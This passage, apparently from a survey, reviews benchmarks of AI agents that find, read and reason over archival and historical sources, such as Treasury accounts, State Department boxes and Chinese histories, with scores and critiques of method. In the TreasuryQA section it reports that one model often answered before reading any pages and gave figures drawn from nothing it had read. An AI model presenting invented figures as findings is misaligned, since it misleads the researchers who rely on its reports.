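Bian and colleagues traced every correct document that was missing from TRACE's top ten:

- 36.8% came up in a search, but the agent judged them irrelevant.
- 36.5% never came up.
- 9.3% stayed on hold.
- 17.4% were on the final list but ranked too low.

The agent's search therefore accounts for 82.6% of the misses, and the final ranking accounts for the rest. Bian and colleagues conclude that judging relevance is the largest source of error. It leads the second-largest cause by very little, but the conclusion is stronger if documents on hold are included, because the agent then saw but did not accept 46.1% of the missing documents.

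Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. If the agent had already found an equally good passage elsewhere, the answer key would still count the rejected one as a miss. A historian would have to read the rejected passages to find out how often this happened.

A more lenient agent finds more relevant documents but gives the historian more to read. With an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, TRACE had a higher recall@10 of 0.884. It accepted an average of 10.4 documents per question instead of 7.0, but only 24% of them were in the answer key, compared with 39%. Historians can quickly discard an irrelevant document, but they may never learn about a relevant one that the agent rejected.

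Bad plans are rarer but lead to wrong answers more often. TRACE failed to split 18 of the multi-source questions and got 13 of those 18 wrong, a failure rate of 72% compared with the usual 20%.

Agents also overlook evidence outside archives. In *AtlasNav*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked agents on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Some documents never appeared in the search results, some appeared but the agent did not open them, and in others the agent never reached the decisive passage. When an agent reached all the evidence, it answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

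TRACE's results cover one year, one country and three publications, so it is unclear how far they apply to other archives. Bian and colleagues are preparing a second collection. They have given 24 researchers at six institutions access to TRACE, but have not yet systematically measured whether it helps.

### Searching boxes and folders

Every document in the TRACE test is digitised and searchable, which makes it an easy case. For most archival records, researchers have only a finding aid to work from.

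No published test appears to have given an AI agent an archive's finding aids and scored whether it chose the right box. The closest is a 2025 exercise called SUSHI (Searching Unseen Sources for Historical Information). *NTCIR-18 SUSHI Pilot Task Overview*, by Suzuki, Oard and colleagues, describes its collection of 31,681 US State Department documents from the 1960s and early 1970s, which fill 1,336 folders in 126 boxes. The documents are digitised, but the exercise simulated a mostly undigitised archive by giving the search systems only the folder labels and five documents from each box, about 2% of the collection.

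The organisers wrote 45 topics, such as marijuana consumption in Brazil, and three library science students identified the relevant documents. Each system then ranked the folders it would look in. The approach relies on the idea that documents in the same box tend to be about similar things, so a few scanned pages can help locate the rest. *Known by the Company it Keeps* (2023) had tested this idea earlier.

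One of the best systems ranked a box with relevant material first for 47% of the topics. A system that used only the folder descriptions did so for 18%. With so few topics, each figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, but the gap is large enough to suggest that scanning even a few pages per box is worthwhile. For 11 topics, none of the 37 entries had a relevant folder in its top five. Such mistakes waste a lot of time in a paper archive, where ordering and examining one box can easily take half a day.

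SUSHI tested ranking systems rather than agents. *Biting Into SUSHI*, by Oard, Bhardwaj and Ishita, describes the University of Maryland's entries, which merged several rankings and added folders from the same box or with the same subject code. The entries stopped after producing a list, whereas a researcher who finds a reference to another office's files in a box can order those files next. An agent might be able to do the same.

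Archivists have begun to try language models on finding aids. *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future* (Hindi, 2026) describes a University of Michigan class in which students compared keyword search of finding aids with a tool that takes questions in ordinary language. The article gives no scores for either method. Julia Corrin, the university archivist at Carnegie Mellon, told Hindi that the placement of two documents near each other is itself information. A tool that searches isolated passages can lose that information.

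*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) recreates part of the problem, because its agents can search a drive of scanned files only by file name. But they can open any file immediately, whereas a reader in an archive has to decide which box is worth spending half a day on. SUSHI's collection could be used to test how well agents make that decision. The evaluator would reveal a box's contents only after the agent requested that box, and would count how many boxes the agent requested before it found the relevant documents.

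## How do agents perform when they must find, read and calculate in one task?

Transcription and search tests each measure one stage of the work, but errors compound when an agent has to do every stage. Suppose an agent finds the right page 90% of the time, reads it correctly 90% of the time and calculates correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it answers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 77%, of questions correctly. If a question needs one figure from each of six volumes, the agent has to find and read a page correctly six times, and its score falls to 27%.

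In practice, errors are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong volume may notice and go back, and it can catch a misread digit by checking a table's totals. But a single faint page can make every attempt fail. Multiplying the scores from separate tests therefore gives only a rough estimate of how the agent would score on the whole task. Several groups have built benchmarks that test the whole task.

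### OfficeQA

Databricks, which sells software for managing and analysing company data, released one of the first of these benchmarks in late 2025. It wanted a public stand-in for its customers' private documents and chose the *Treasury Bulletin*, a periodical of financial tables that the US Treasury has published since 1939. The issues before 1996 are scans. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA* describes 246 questions that are difficult because they require care rather than expertise. An easy one asks for US spending on national defence in the calendar year 1940. The table's yearly totals are for fiscal years, so the agent has to add up the months. A hard one asks for a straight-line forecast of the Agriculture Department's spending in 1999 from the figures for 1990 to 1998. People took an average of 50 minutes per question on a sample of the test, most of it spent finding the figures.

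The first scores depended heavily on the form of the documents. With PDFs, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 43.5% of the questions correctly and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 about 37%. Databricks then supplied parsed text, which software had already extracted from the pages, with the tables in a structured form. Claude's score rose by 30.2 percentage points and GPT-5.1's by only 9.1, which put Claude ahead. The PDF test had been uneven because OpenAI's file-search service converted the PDFs automatically, while the Claude agent had to install its own PDF software.

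*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents on 89,000 pages of the *Bulletin*. It includes only the 133 questions that at least one of two earlier agents had got wrong. Scores are low partly because it leaves out the other 113, which both agents could already answer. To separate the stages, the researchers gave some agents the whole collection and others only the pages they needed, either as PDFs or as parsed text.

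| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents, as PDFs | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
| All documents, as parsed text | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| Exact pages, as PDFs | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Exact pages, as parsed text | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% | 59.6% |

On OfficeQA Pro, giving agents parsed text raised their scores by an average of 12.5 points, giving them the exact pages raised scores by 17.5, and giving them both raised scores by 25.6. Even with both, the agents got about 40% of the questions wrong, mostly because they rounded too early or applied the wrong statistical formula. About 62% of the questions need more than basic arithmetic, so a low score is weaker evidence of poor archival skill than it first appears. An agent that gets the calculation wrong may still find the right figures, and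 a historian could use those to run the regression separately.

The scores with PDFs also understate how well the models can read, because all the agents used OCR and other PDF software instead of the model's own vision. Misread numbers and misaligned tables caused 40–50% of their failures. In a later Databricks run that did use vision, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.1%, according to Agentpedia, a website for software developers. The second figure matches Opus 4.6's score in March, but the set-ups probably differed, so the match doesn't show a lack of progress between the two versions.

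Scores also depended on the parsing software. One agent, run with three different models, averaged 50.4% on text from Databricks' own parser, 38.4% on text from the open-source Docling and 31.1% on text from unstructured.io. Databricks sells the winning parser, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The Treasury often revised its figures, so the same statistic can have different values in successive issues. Agents were instructed to use the latest value, but they often stopped at the first plausible one. In one case, an agent used figures from the June 2010 issue instead of the September issue and was wrong by $21 million, or 0.01%. Attempts to make agents check for revisions led them to search repeatedly until they filled their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and lost track of results they had already confirmed.

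### A second corpus

By the summer of 2026, developers had been improving their agents on OfficeQA for months, and Databricks could not tell whether higher scores meant that agents had become better at this kind of work or only at answering questions about the *Treasury Bulletin*. Seven months after the first version, it released a second with 90 questions on documents the agents had not practised on. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes the new corpus, about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages of the federal government's accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024. The Treasury released these accounts as a single dataset for the 250th anniversary of the United States.

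The new corpus is much closer to what historians use. One question asks how much the government paid John Jay as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793, and which warrants covered the payments. The page lists four payments to Jay, but only those from July and November count, and the agent has to know that "do." means "ditto". Other early volumes use the long "s" and have tables on wide fold-out sheets. The accounts later switch from calendar to fiscal years, and the same kind of spending can change its name, unit and place in the volume. Questions draw on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro, which gives agents more chances to make an error.

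Databricks first used the questions in a competition. Eleven academic teams built agents without seeing the documents in advance. Their agents averaged 41.1%, and the winner scored 63.3%.

Five models running in their makers' own harnesses averaged 26.0%. The same models averaged 24.0 points more in Genie, an agent harness that Databricks sells. Across four leading models the gain was smaller, from 37.5% to 52.8%. Databricks attributes the difference to the harness, but Genie also parses the whole collection in advance. That parsing may account for much of the gain, since parsed text added 6 to 20 points in OfficeQA Pro with no change of harness.

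The cost saving is harder to dispute. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Fable 5 tended to get stuck repeatedly trying to parse many documents, and an average attempt cost $37.36. In Genie, it scored 14.4 points higher at about a ninth of the cost, not counting the one-off cost of parsing the collection.

### An archive that exists only as images

Ritiz Tambi and colleagues at Veris AI used the same accounts for *TreasuryQA Bench* in October 2026 but withheld the parsed text. Their agents had to search 1,435 image-only PDFs, totaling 118,524 pages, on a simulated Dropbox drive that Veris had built from recordings of the real service. An agent picks a file by its name, then sends a link and the page numbers to a document reader made by Reducto, which returns those pages as text and tables. Half of the volumes that hold the answers have at least 594 pages, so an agent that finds the right file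 must still find the right pages.

Each of the 70 questions has one number as its answer. Ten agents each tried every question three times, for 2,100 attempts. Every attempt began with a fresh copy of the drive and lasted at most 30 minutes. Web search was off, and a grading program accepted answers within a narrow range around the correct value.

In one question, agents must find the combined balance of the states' unemployment trust fund accounts on 30 June 1945, excluding the railroad account. The answer is on page 668 of a 766-page file, in a row labelled only "Subtotal". The figure is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is so faint that it looks like a 6. An agent can check the digit by subtracting withdrawals from receipts or by adding up the 51 state and territorial balances. Eleven of the 30 attempts were correct, and 16 had a 6 in place of the 8.

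The wrong answer is $2,000 too low, an error of 0.00003%, which is too small to affect any study of unemployment insurance. Strict marking is still reasonable, because the same misreading in the first digit would cause a very large error, and an agent that doesn't check one digit may not check another. But a score under this rule can be lower than the share of answers a historian could use.

| Agent's model | Attempts correct (95% confidence interval) | Questions correct all three times | Attempts correct, very blurry scans | Cost per attempt | Median minutes |
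|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% (55.7–73.3) | 45.7% | 60% | $1.56 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% (50.0–70.0) | 45.7% | 50% | $2.45 | 16.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% (41.0–61.4) | 38.6% | 25% | $0.62 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0% (40.5–61.4) | 37.1% | 37% | $1.74 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% (31.9–51.9) | 27.1% | 12% | $1.19 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1% (28.1–46.2) | 17.1% | 20% | $0.25 | 8.8 |
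| Kimi K3 | 27.6% (18.6–36.7) | 18.6% | 5% | $2.55 | 7.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1% (19.0–35.7) | 11.4% | 7% | $0.24 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1% (11.4–25.2) | 4.3% | 3% | $3.55 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% (10.0–24.3) | 8.6% | 3% | $1.17 | 2.4 |

The confidence intervals are wide because there are only 70 questions. Opus's lead over Argon is not statistically significant, and no agent is significantly ahead of the one below it. The gap between the top and bottom agents is far too large to be chance. None of the ten agents ran on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described in September as a version of the company's most capable model, so 64.8% may not have been the best score achievable at the time.

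**Blurred scans.** The average agent got 46% of attempts right on clear scans, 47% on blurry ones and 22% on very blurry ones. Moderate blur seems to do little harm, but severe blur seems to halve the score. The ranking also changes. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best agent on clear scans with 73%, got 25% on very blurry ones. These groups contain different questions, though, which could explain some of the difference. Blurring the same pages by different amounts would be a cleaner experiment. The causes of failure do suggest that the images matter, since misread digits spoiled 7% of the answers from clear scans and 56% of those from very blurry ones.

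Looking at the page image instead of relying on Reducto's text did not reliably prevent misreading. On very blurry scans, Gemini 3.8 Flash viewed the page in nearly all of its attempts, but more than half of the answers it gave were still misreadings.

Argon reached the 30-minute limit without an answer in 58 of its 210 attempts (28%). When it did give a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Opus. The benchmark scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one, but a historian would usually prefer no figure to a wrong one, so Argon might be the better assistant for historians.

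**Repeated errors.** An agent usually got a question right in all three attempts or in none. In 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and question, it gave the same wrong number all three times. Across agents, 62% of the wrong numbers came from more than one agent. A majority vote across all the attempts would solve at most 50 of the 70 questions, even though at least one attempt was right on 68. As in Humphries's transcription test, matching answers can all be wrong. One likely reason is that all the agents used the same reader, Reducto, so a digit it misread could mislead them all.

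Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36%. Running out of time came next, followed by copying a printed figure that the table's own totals contradicted. In 36 attempts, Grok gave a number before it had opened any pages, often just after a failed upload, and one of its answers was 1234.56. In about half of Grok's failures, the figures in the reply did not come from anything it had read.

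The tools also caused failures. Reducto's description of its reader listed an option that the service accepted only with an extra instruction, which led to 1,317 refused calls. The description also wrongly indicated that agents could upload files from their own disks, which led to 411 more. Claude Sonnet often sent a new download link instead of reusing a file it had already uploaded, and more than a quarter of its calls to the reader failed. Coping with confusing software is part of real work, but these failures are weak evidence of whether a model can read an old account book.

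The evaluation cost $3,218 in model fees, not counting Reducto's charges. Dividing each agent's fees by its number of correct answers gives about $0.68 per correct answer for DeepSeek, $1.20 for Sol, $2.41 for Opus and nearly $20 for Grok. The cost to a researcher would be higher, because someone still has to check which answers are correct.

Tambi and colleagues built every question around a table cell that could be confirmed from the page's totals, which favours faint and hard-to-read figures. The scores may therefore be lower than on a random sample of questions about the accounts. Veris AI, which released the benchmark with Reducto, also has a commercial interest in the simulated drive.

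### Workplace documents as frozen text

All of these benchmarks use US Treasury publications, and an agent could do well on them without being good at anything else. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,664 documents from eight fields, including farming, law and medicine. The documents total 372 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, so no model could take in all the documents for one field at once. An agent receives one field's documents, has no internet access, and works by typing commands. The answer to each of the 362 questions is a single number.

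The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7%, but their results varied widely by field. Gemini got 72% of the business questions right and GPT-5.5 got 38%, while in finance GPT-5.5 led 54% to 41%. Each field has between 29 and 71 questions, so some of this variation is chance. The gap in business is still large enough to suggest that a ranking based only on Treasury tables might not hold for parish registers.

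The collections are frozen, so every agent sees the same files whenever it is tested. Guo and his co-authors also converted everything to plain text in advance. Their software failed on 31,300 of the 764,550 PDF pages, about 4%, and those pages were left out of the test. Leaving them out keeps the test fair, because no question depends on a page that the agent cannot see. It probably also removes many of the worst pages, the ones that make archival work hard.

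The wording of the questions also makes them difficult. Guo and colleagues replaced names with indirect descriptions so that agents could not find the evidence with a single keyword search. One question refers to a type of renewable energy only as "the technology-specific capital-buildout exception". Historians would rarely face this problem, because people who consult an archive normally know the name of what they are looking for. The questions are otherwise realistic, since agents have to reconcile different units, dates and definitions across several files.

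The arrangement of the documents greatly affected GPT-5.5's score. On a sample of 104 questions, it scored 54.8% when Guo and colleagues gave it only the relevant collection, 38.5% when they put the documents from all eight fields into one pile, and 56.7% when they sorted all those documents into labelled folders. Folders helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro much less. It scored 46.2% with only the relevant collection, 37.5% with the single pile and 40.4% with folders. An archive's arrangement by office or department could help a good agent in the same way.

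### What the set-up changes

The clearest evidence of how much the harness matters comes from Guo and colleagues, who kept the questions and the text constant. GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% in a minimal harness that only lets the model run commands, 68.3% in OpenHands, a fuller harness originally built for programming, and 60.6% in a third harness, OpenClaw. Compared with the minimal harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 5.8 points higher in OpenHands but 4.8 points lower in OpenClaw, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, dropped from 11.5% to 2.9% in OpenHands. A harness that improves one model's score can therefore lower another's. *TreasuryQA Bench* mostly pairs each company's models with that company's own harness, so it cannot show how much of Opus's lead over Sol is due to Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The model clearly matters too, since Opus scored 23 points higher than Sonnet when both ran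 in Claude Code.

Time limits vary as much as harnesses do. In *OfficeQA Pro*, the Claude Opus 4.6 agent averaged 31.2 minutes per question when it had to search all the PDFs, but 5.3 minutes with parsed text. A 30-minute limit would probably have stopped many of its attempts on the PDFs. A time limit is therefore more likely to cut an agent off when the documents are images.

It is less clear how much a longer limit would help. Argon's score on the Treasury accounts would have risen from 60% to about 83% if it had finished its 58 incomplete attempts with its usual accuracy, but those questions were probably harder than average. Its work already contained the answer in only seven of the 58 cases, and counting those would raise its score to 63%. The agents in AGORA had an hour and up to 200 steps. Most of their correct answers came fairly early, and very long attempts usually failed. None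 of these tests shows what would happen if a historian let an agent run overnight.

Live sources make results harder to reproduce. About 22% of the questions in OfficeQA Pro need a figure from the web, such as an exchange rate or a price index, and agents were sometimes marked wrong for picking a slightly different version of the index. Tambi and colleagues froze the documents but relied on a live reader, and Reducto changed its list of tools while the test was running. Repeating the test with the same models might give different scores. A fully frozen test avoids this problem but leaves out things that happen in real archives, such as a catalogue going offline or somebody adding a file halfway through a project.

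The human baselines appear to contradict each other. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave 30 questions to three people who had helped write other parts of the benchmark. When they had to search the whole collection, these people got 34.6% right and took 31.4 minutes per question, while the agents working from PDFs got 50.0% right in 15.4 minutes. When given the exact pages, the people got 51.1% right and the agents got 71.1%. In AGORA, however, graduate researchers got 82.5% of 40 questions right, while the best model got 60.0%.

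The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues had removed every question that three models could all answer but had not removed questions that were easy for people, which tilts the comparison towards humans. The 30 questions for the Treasury test came from the full set, including the easy ones that earlier agents had already solved. Working conditions differed too. The AGORA researchers could search plain text in an ordinary editor, while the Treasury group had to look through scans on a website with basic search and knew they were being timed.

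The people in the Treasury test also lost marks for obvious slips, such as answering "19.519 trillion" when the question asked for millions. Their most common mistake, which was more serious, was choosing a closely related but wrong figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. The agents' typical problem with the PDFs was simply reading the pages, which the people had no trouble doing.

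## Can historical judgement be scored?

Two historians who check a figure copied from a Treasury account against the page will usually agree on whether it is correct, but they may disagree about what it means or whether it matters. Hufe and colleagues argue that a single metric can rarely capture the best historical work, unlike work in sciences such as chemistry, where a system can aim for a higher reaction yield. Because history has no equivalent, they want developers to build tools that work alongside historians rather than agents that do the research alone.

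Other researchers have tried to score historical judgement anyway, either by asking questions with only one defensible answer or by listing what a good answer should contain. Hufe and colleagues say "rarely", not "never", so the dispute is mostly about how much these methods leave out.

### Questions with one right answer

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. Its benchmark, HistBench, has 414 questions on sources in 29 languages, though more than half are in English. Of these questions, 306 require an exact answer, such as a name or date, and the other 108 are multiple choice.

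In one of the hardest questions, the agent sees a deed from early 18th-century New England in which a sachem (a Native American leader) named Quequenap conveys land. The agent must choose how a man called Johan Pattukqua was connected to Quequenap: he witnessed the deed, was the sachem's scribe, had owned part of the land, received the land, or was a friend. To answer, the agent has to read the handwriting and work out each person's role in the transaction.

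More than 40 people wrote the questions. Research assistants wrote most of the 166 Level 1 questions, graduate students and early-career researchers most of the 172 at Level 2, and senior scholars most of the 76 at Level 3. A question's level depends on six criteria: the source's rarity, language, format and legibility, the number of disciplines involved, and the amount of reasoning required.

Every question then went through three reviews. Project staff and volunteers checked that it was clear and original. Next, several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, tried it without the supporting material, and Qiu and colleagues dropped it if more than two answered correctly. Finally, reviewers trained in history checked its rigour. Dropping questions this way lowers the scores of the models used in the second review, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the systems tested.

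Qiu and colleagues also built HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for reading manuscripts, translating, searching for images and finding scholarly literature. These are the percentages each system answered correctly in one attempt:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with web search | 18.1 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| o4-mini-high with web search | 28.9 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
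| HistAgent (GPT-4o) | 28.9 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 27.5 |
| Open Deep Research, a general agent (GPT-4o) | 16.3 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 13.9 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Grok 3 with web search | 13.3 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with web search | 11.4 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

The 2026 conference version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* gives HistAgent a score of 28.5% and leaves GPT-4o's at 18.6%. It still covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published HistBench scores for newer ones, so the table shows what models could do in the first half of 2025.

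HistAgent's tools clearly helped GPT-4o, but o3 with ordinary web search scored higher. HistAgent matches or outperforms o3, as Qiu and colleagues say it does, only if HistAgent gets two attempts (36.5%) and o3 gets one. Guessing also contributes a little to every score. The multiple-choice questions have four options each, so answering them at random would earn about 6.5% on the whole test.

Every system did better on Level 3 than on Level 1, which is the oddest result. o3's gap is 25 percentage points, far too large to be chance. The levels seem to reflect what historians find difficult, and a dead language may be less of an obstacle to a model than an obscure fact. Qiu and colleagues may also have applied their criteria loosely. One Level 1 question is which papyrus a passage of ancient Greek comes from, although the criteria put dead languages at Level 3.

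Some of the questions involve little judgement. One shows a picture of a man and asks for his name. HistAgent ran a reverse image search, which identified him as Veit Rudolph Speckle, an engraver who worked on a 16th-century book of plants. It then looked for scholarship to confirm this. A historian would find that useful, but there was no conflicting evidence to weigh. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that all their questions are closed and that open questions are a critical part of historical research. They left out open questions because these are much harder to mark.

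### Marking with a rubric

In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to score open-ended answers. Their benchmark, ProHist-Bench, covers the examinations that selected China's civil servants for about 1,300 years. Of its 400 questions, 90 ask for the meaning of a term, 150 for an account of the facts and 120 for historical reasoning. The other 40 ask the model to write an essay as an examination candidate.

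Each question has its own rubric, a list of scoring criteria that averages 27 items. Six historians wrote 100 questions each, along with reference answers and rubrics, using 125 scholarly works and historical texts. They tried using language models to help with the answers but stopped because the models misunderstood terms and often failed to identify the subject of a sentence in ancient texts. For everything except the essays, they drafted the criteria, read what models wrote, and revised any criterion that was too coarse. At least one other historian reviewed each question, a third settled disagreements, and two senior historians checked the whole set.

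A fact is usually worth 3 points, reasoning from evidence 4, and a comparison of scholars' views 5. An invented source costs 5 points, and a wrong conversion from a Chinese reign year to a Western date costs 3. The final score is:

score = (points earned − penalties) / (all points available), with a minimum of zero

Suppose a 39-point rubric awards 3 points for each of ten facts and the other 9 across two items, reasoning from evidence and comparing scholars' views. An answer that gives eight facts but invents a source earns 24 points and loses 5, for a score of 19, or 49%. An answer that gives only three facts but reasons from evidence and compares the scholars' views scores 18, or 46%, though many historians would prefer it.

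The example is invented, but the real rubrics also favour facts. About 59% of their criteria concern facts, and fewer than 1% concern scholars' views. Even at 5 points each, the criteria on scholars' views together carry only a few per cent of the weight of the factual ones.

A long answer that covers everything also has an advantage. Gao and colleagues compared their standard prompt with one that told the model to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, and to list the different views on any controversy. These are some of the scores on all the questions except the essays:

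| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt listing what to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 31.0 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 22.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 14.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 13.0 | 26.0 |

Claude's score doubled with no change in the model. A low score under the standard prompt may therefore mean only that the model left out material it could have included if the prompt had asked for it.

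Gao and colleagues also had about 20 history professors and PhD students answer questions. They scored 29.3 from memory and 60.7 with reference works. The best models scored about 34, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that models are assistants and not yet independent scholars. But those models had no reference works, and they scored slightly higher than the historians did from memory. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same reference works the historians used. The closest Gao and colleagues came was to supply passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which on average helped less than the more detailed prompt did.

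Models did worst on the criteria for scholars' views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of these criteria, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models cannot resolve conflicts between historical records. But they define the category as presenting recent scholarship and connecting different scholars' arguments. A model without access to a library could fail at that and still be able to compare two conflicting records.

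Scores were highest on the essays, where the best model, Qwen3-Max, got 87.1. The examinations had strict rules about structure, and candidates could be disqualified for writing a taboo word, such as an emperor's name. The rubric therefore takes off 60 points for breaking the rules, which are easy to check. The reign dates are less reliable. A model would lose 3 points for converting a reign year incorrectly, but an English example asks for an essay from "the 46th year of Qianlong (1749)", when that year was 1781.

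### Putting scattered events in order

*Records of the Grand Historian*, or *Shiji*, is a history of China up to about 94 BCE. It covers different people in separate chapters, so evidence about one war may be spread over several biographies, with a date in only one of them. Historians have to decide which passages describe the same events before they can put them in order. This takes judgement, but a program can score the resulting dates.

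*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for this work. The system first identifies the people, dates and flashbacks in each sentence, then groups neighbouring sentences that belong to the same time and puts the groups in order. It can use a date from one biography to narrow down the date of a passage in another, but only after checking that both describe the same event or period. It links every date to the sentences that support it, so a historian can reject one inference without discarding the whole timeline.

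Lu and colleagues tested the system on 244 sentences about three people: Liu Bang, who founded the Han dynasty, his rival Xiang Yu and his administrator Xiao He. Experts had already assigned each sentence a range of months. The score is the overlap between the correct and predicted ranges:

score = (months in both ranges) / (months in either range)

If the correct range is March to June and the system predicts May to August, two months are in both ranges and six are in at least one, for a score of 33%. To score a whole case, Lu and colleagues add up the months for all its sentences before dividing.

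The system scored 86.2%, people working without AI scored 81.3%, and a model that had to do the whole task from one prompt scored 17.1%. When all the evidence was in one biography, the system scored 100%. When the task required connecting two biographies, the system scored 71.2% and the people scored 67.1%.

The comparison with people is weak, because only six took part and each did a different case. One careful or careless participant could have reversed the result. The system also had three attempts at each case and combined the answers. Its advantage in speed is more convincing, since the three runs together took 14 minutes and the people took 92.

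Lu and colleagues used modern Chinese translations so that the test would not depend on how well a model reads Classical Chinese. That was a sensible way to isolate the reasoning, but a historian working from the original would have to read the Classical Chinese as well as reason about it.

The gap between the system and the single prompt is too large for these problems to explain. It also persisted when Lu and colleagues repeated the test with five models, and the system's average score reached 90.7% with Claude Opus 5. A separate experiment tested which part of the work benefits most from a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on questions about whether two passages describe the same event rose from 75.0% to 91.7%, but with only 12 such questions, that is two more correct answers.

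### Old models and new conclusions

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five benchmarks of historical ability and finds that scores fall sharply as the tests become more demanding. Models score lower on open answers than on multiple-choice questions, lower on global history than on Western history, and lower on tests they have not seen in training than on tests they may have seen. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns, but that historical reasoning is beyond the current abilities of even the most advanced ("frontier") models.

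The drops in score are probably real, but not all of them are evidence of a lack of reasoning, because the five benchmarks differ in many ways. If the one with open answers also covers less familiar subjects and is marked more strictly, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the format. A better test would put the same questions to the same models in both formats.

Multiple-choice history questions can also be hard for language models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page describes a benchmark of 36,577 questions about whether past societies around the world had particular features. Models choose between present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent, so they have to distinguish direct evidence from inference. The best of the seven models listed, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 53% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

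The drop in scores from Western to global history may be due more to missing knowledge than to poor reasoning. On Gao and colleagues' questions about China, the American model Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7, while several Chinese models scored more than 20. Scores were also lower for the Liao and Jin dynasties, which left fewer records. A model trained on little text about a place will do badly when it has to answer from memory, but an agent could look up the missing information.

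Hutchinson's conclusion is also about models that are now old. The journal received the paper in November 2025 and accepted it in January 2026, so it cannot cover models released since then, and the benchmarks it compares probably used even older ones. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey from June 2026, reports that the general models researchers had tested on history were mostly GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. It notes that nobody had systematically compared them with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. HiST-LLM's creators saw the same gap. One of them, Jakob Hauser, told the Complexity Science Hub that they wanted to test newer models such as o3.

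Scores on history benchmarks can differ widely between models. On HistBench, o3 scored 32.4% and GPT-4o scored 18.6%, both with web search. But newer reasoning models don't always do better. On ProHist-Bench, with the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 and the older o3 scored 14.7.

The *Shiji* test, which used models from after January 2026, partly supports each side. On their own, even these models did far worse than they did inside Lu and colleagues' system, as Hutchinson might have expected. Inside it, they dated events about as well as people did. Agents can now do this one kind of historical reasoning, but hardly anyone has tested whether current agents can do the other kinds.

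### What a list of criteria leaves out

A benchmark supplies the question, so it cannot test whether the agent would have thought of a good one. The historian Dan Cohen makes a related point about Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote for AI models. After failing its history questions, he argued in his newsletter, *Humane Ingenuity*, that the exam treats intelligence as the ability to answer complicated questions correctly.

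Lu and colleagues give an example of a question that an agent might help to raise. After his defeat at Pengcheng, Liu Bang escaped with a few dozen horsemen, but he soon had an army that could fight again. One chapter describes him gathering scattered soldiers, and another describes Xiao He sending men and supplies from the rear. A historian who read the passages side by side might ask how much each effort contributed to the recovery. Lu and colleagues scored the dates of sentences like these, but they leave it to historians to judge whether the question is worth asking.

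Rubrics also handle gaps in the evidence badly. The last evidence of the Middle Temple hiring builders directly is from 1614. The lack of later evidence could mean that building stopped, records disappeared, or contractors took over the hiring. Whoever writes the rubric must already know the right explanation to give points for it, so nobody can write that criterion for a collection that no historian has studied.

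An answer can also be better than the rubric. If a historian had written a rubric in 2010 for a question about London builders' wages, it would probably have given points for Gilboy's figures. An answer that argued, as Stephenson does, that those figures were contractors' prices would not have earned those points, and a marker might have deducted 5 more for misunderstanding a key term. Gao and colleagues try to avoid this by listing several views where scholars disagree. But they also discarded questions that were too subjective or contested for stable criteria, which are the ones where judgement matters most.

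Historians could instead compare two answers without knowing who wrote them and choose the one that makes the better argument. This would let them reward an idea that nobody had anticipated, but it would be slow and expensive, and they might still disagree.

### Do the experts agree?

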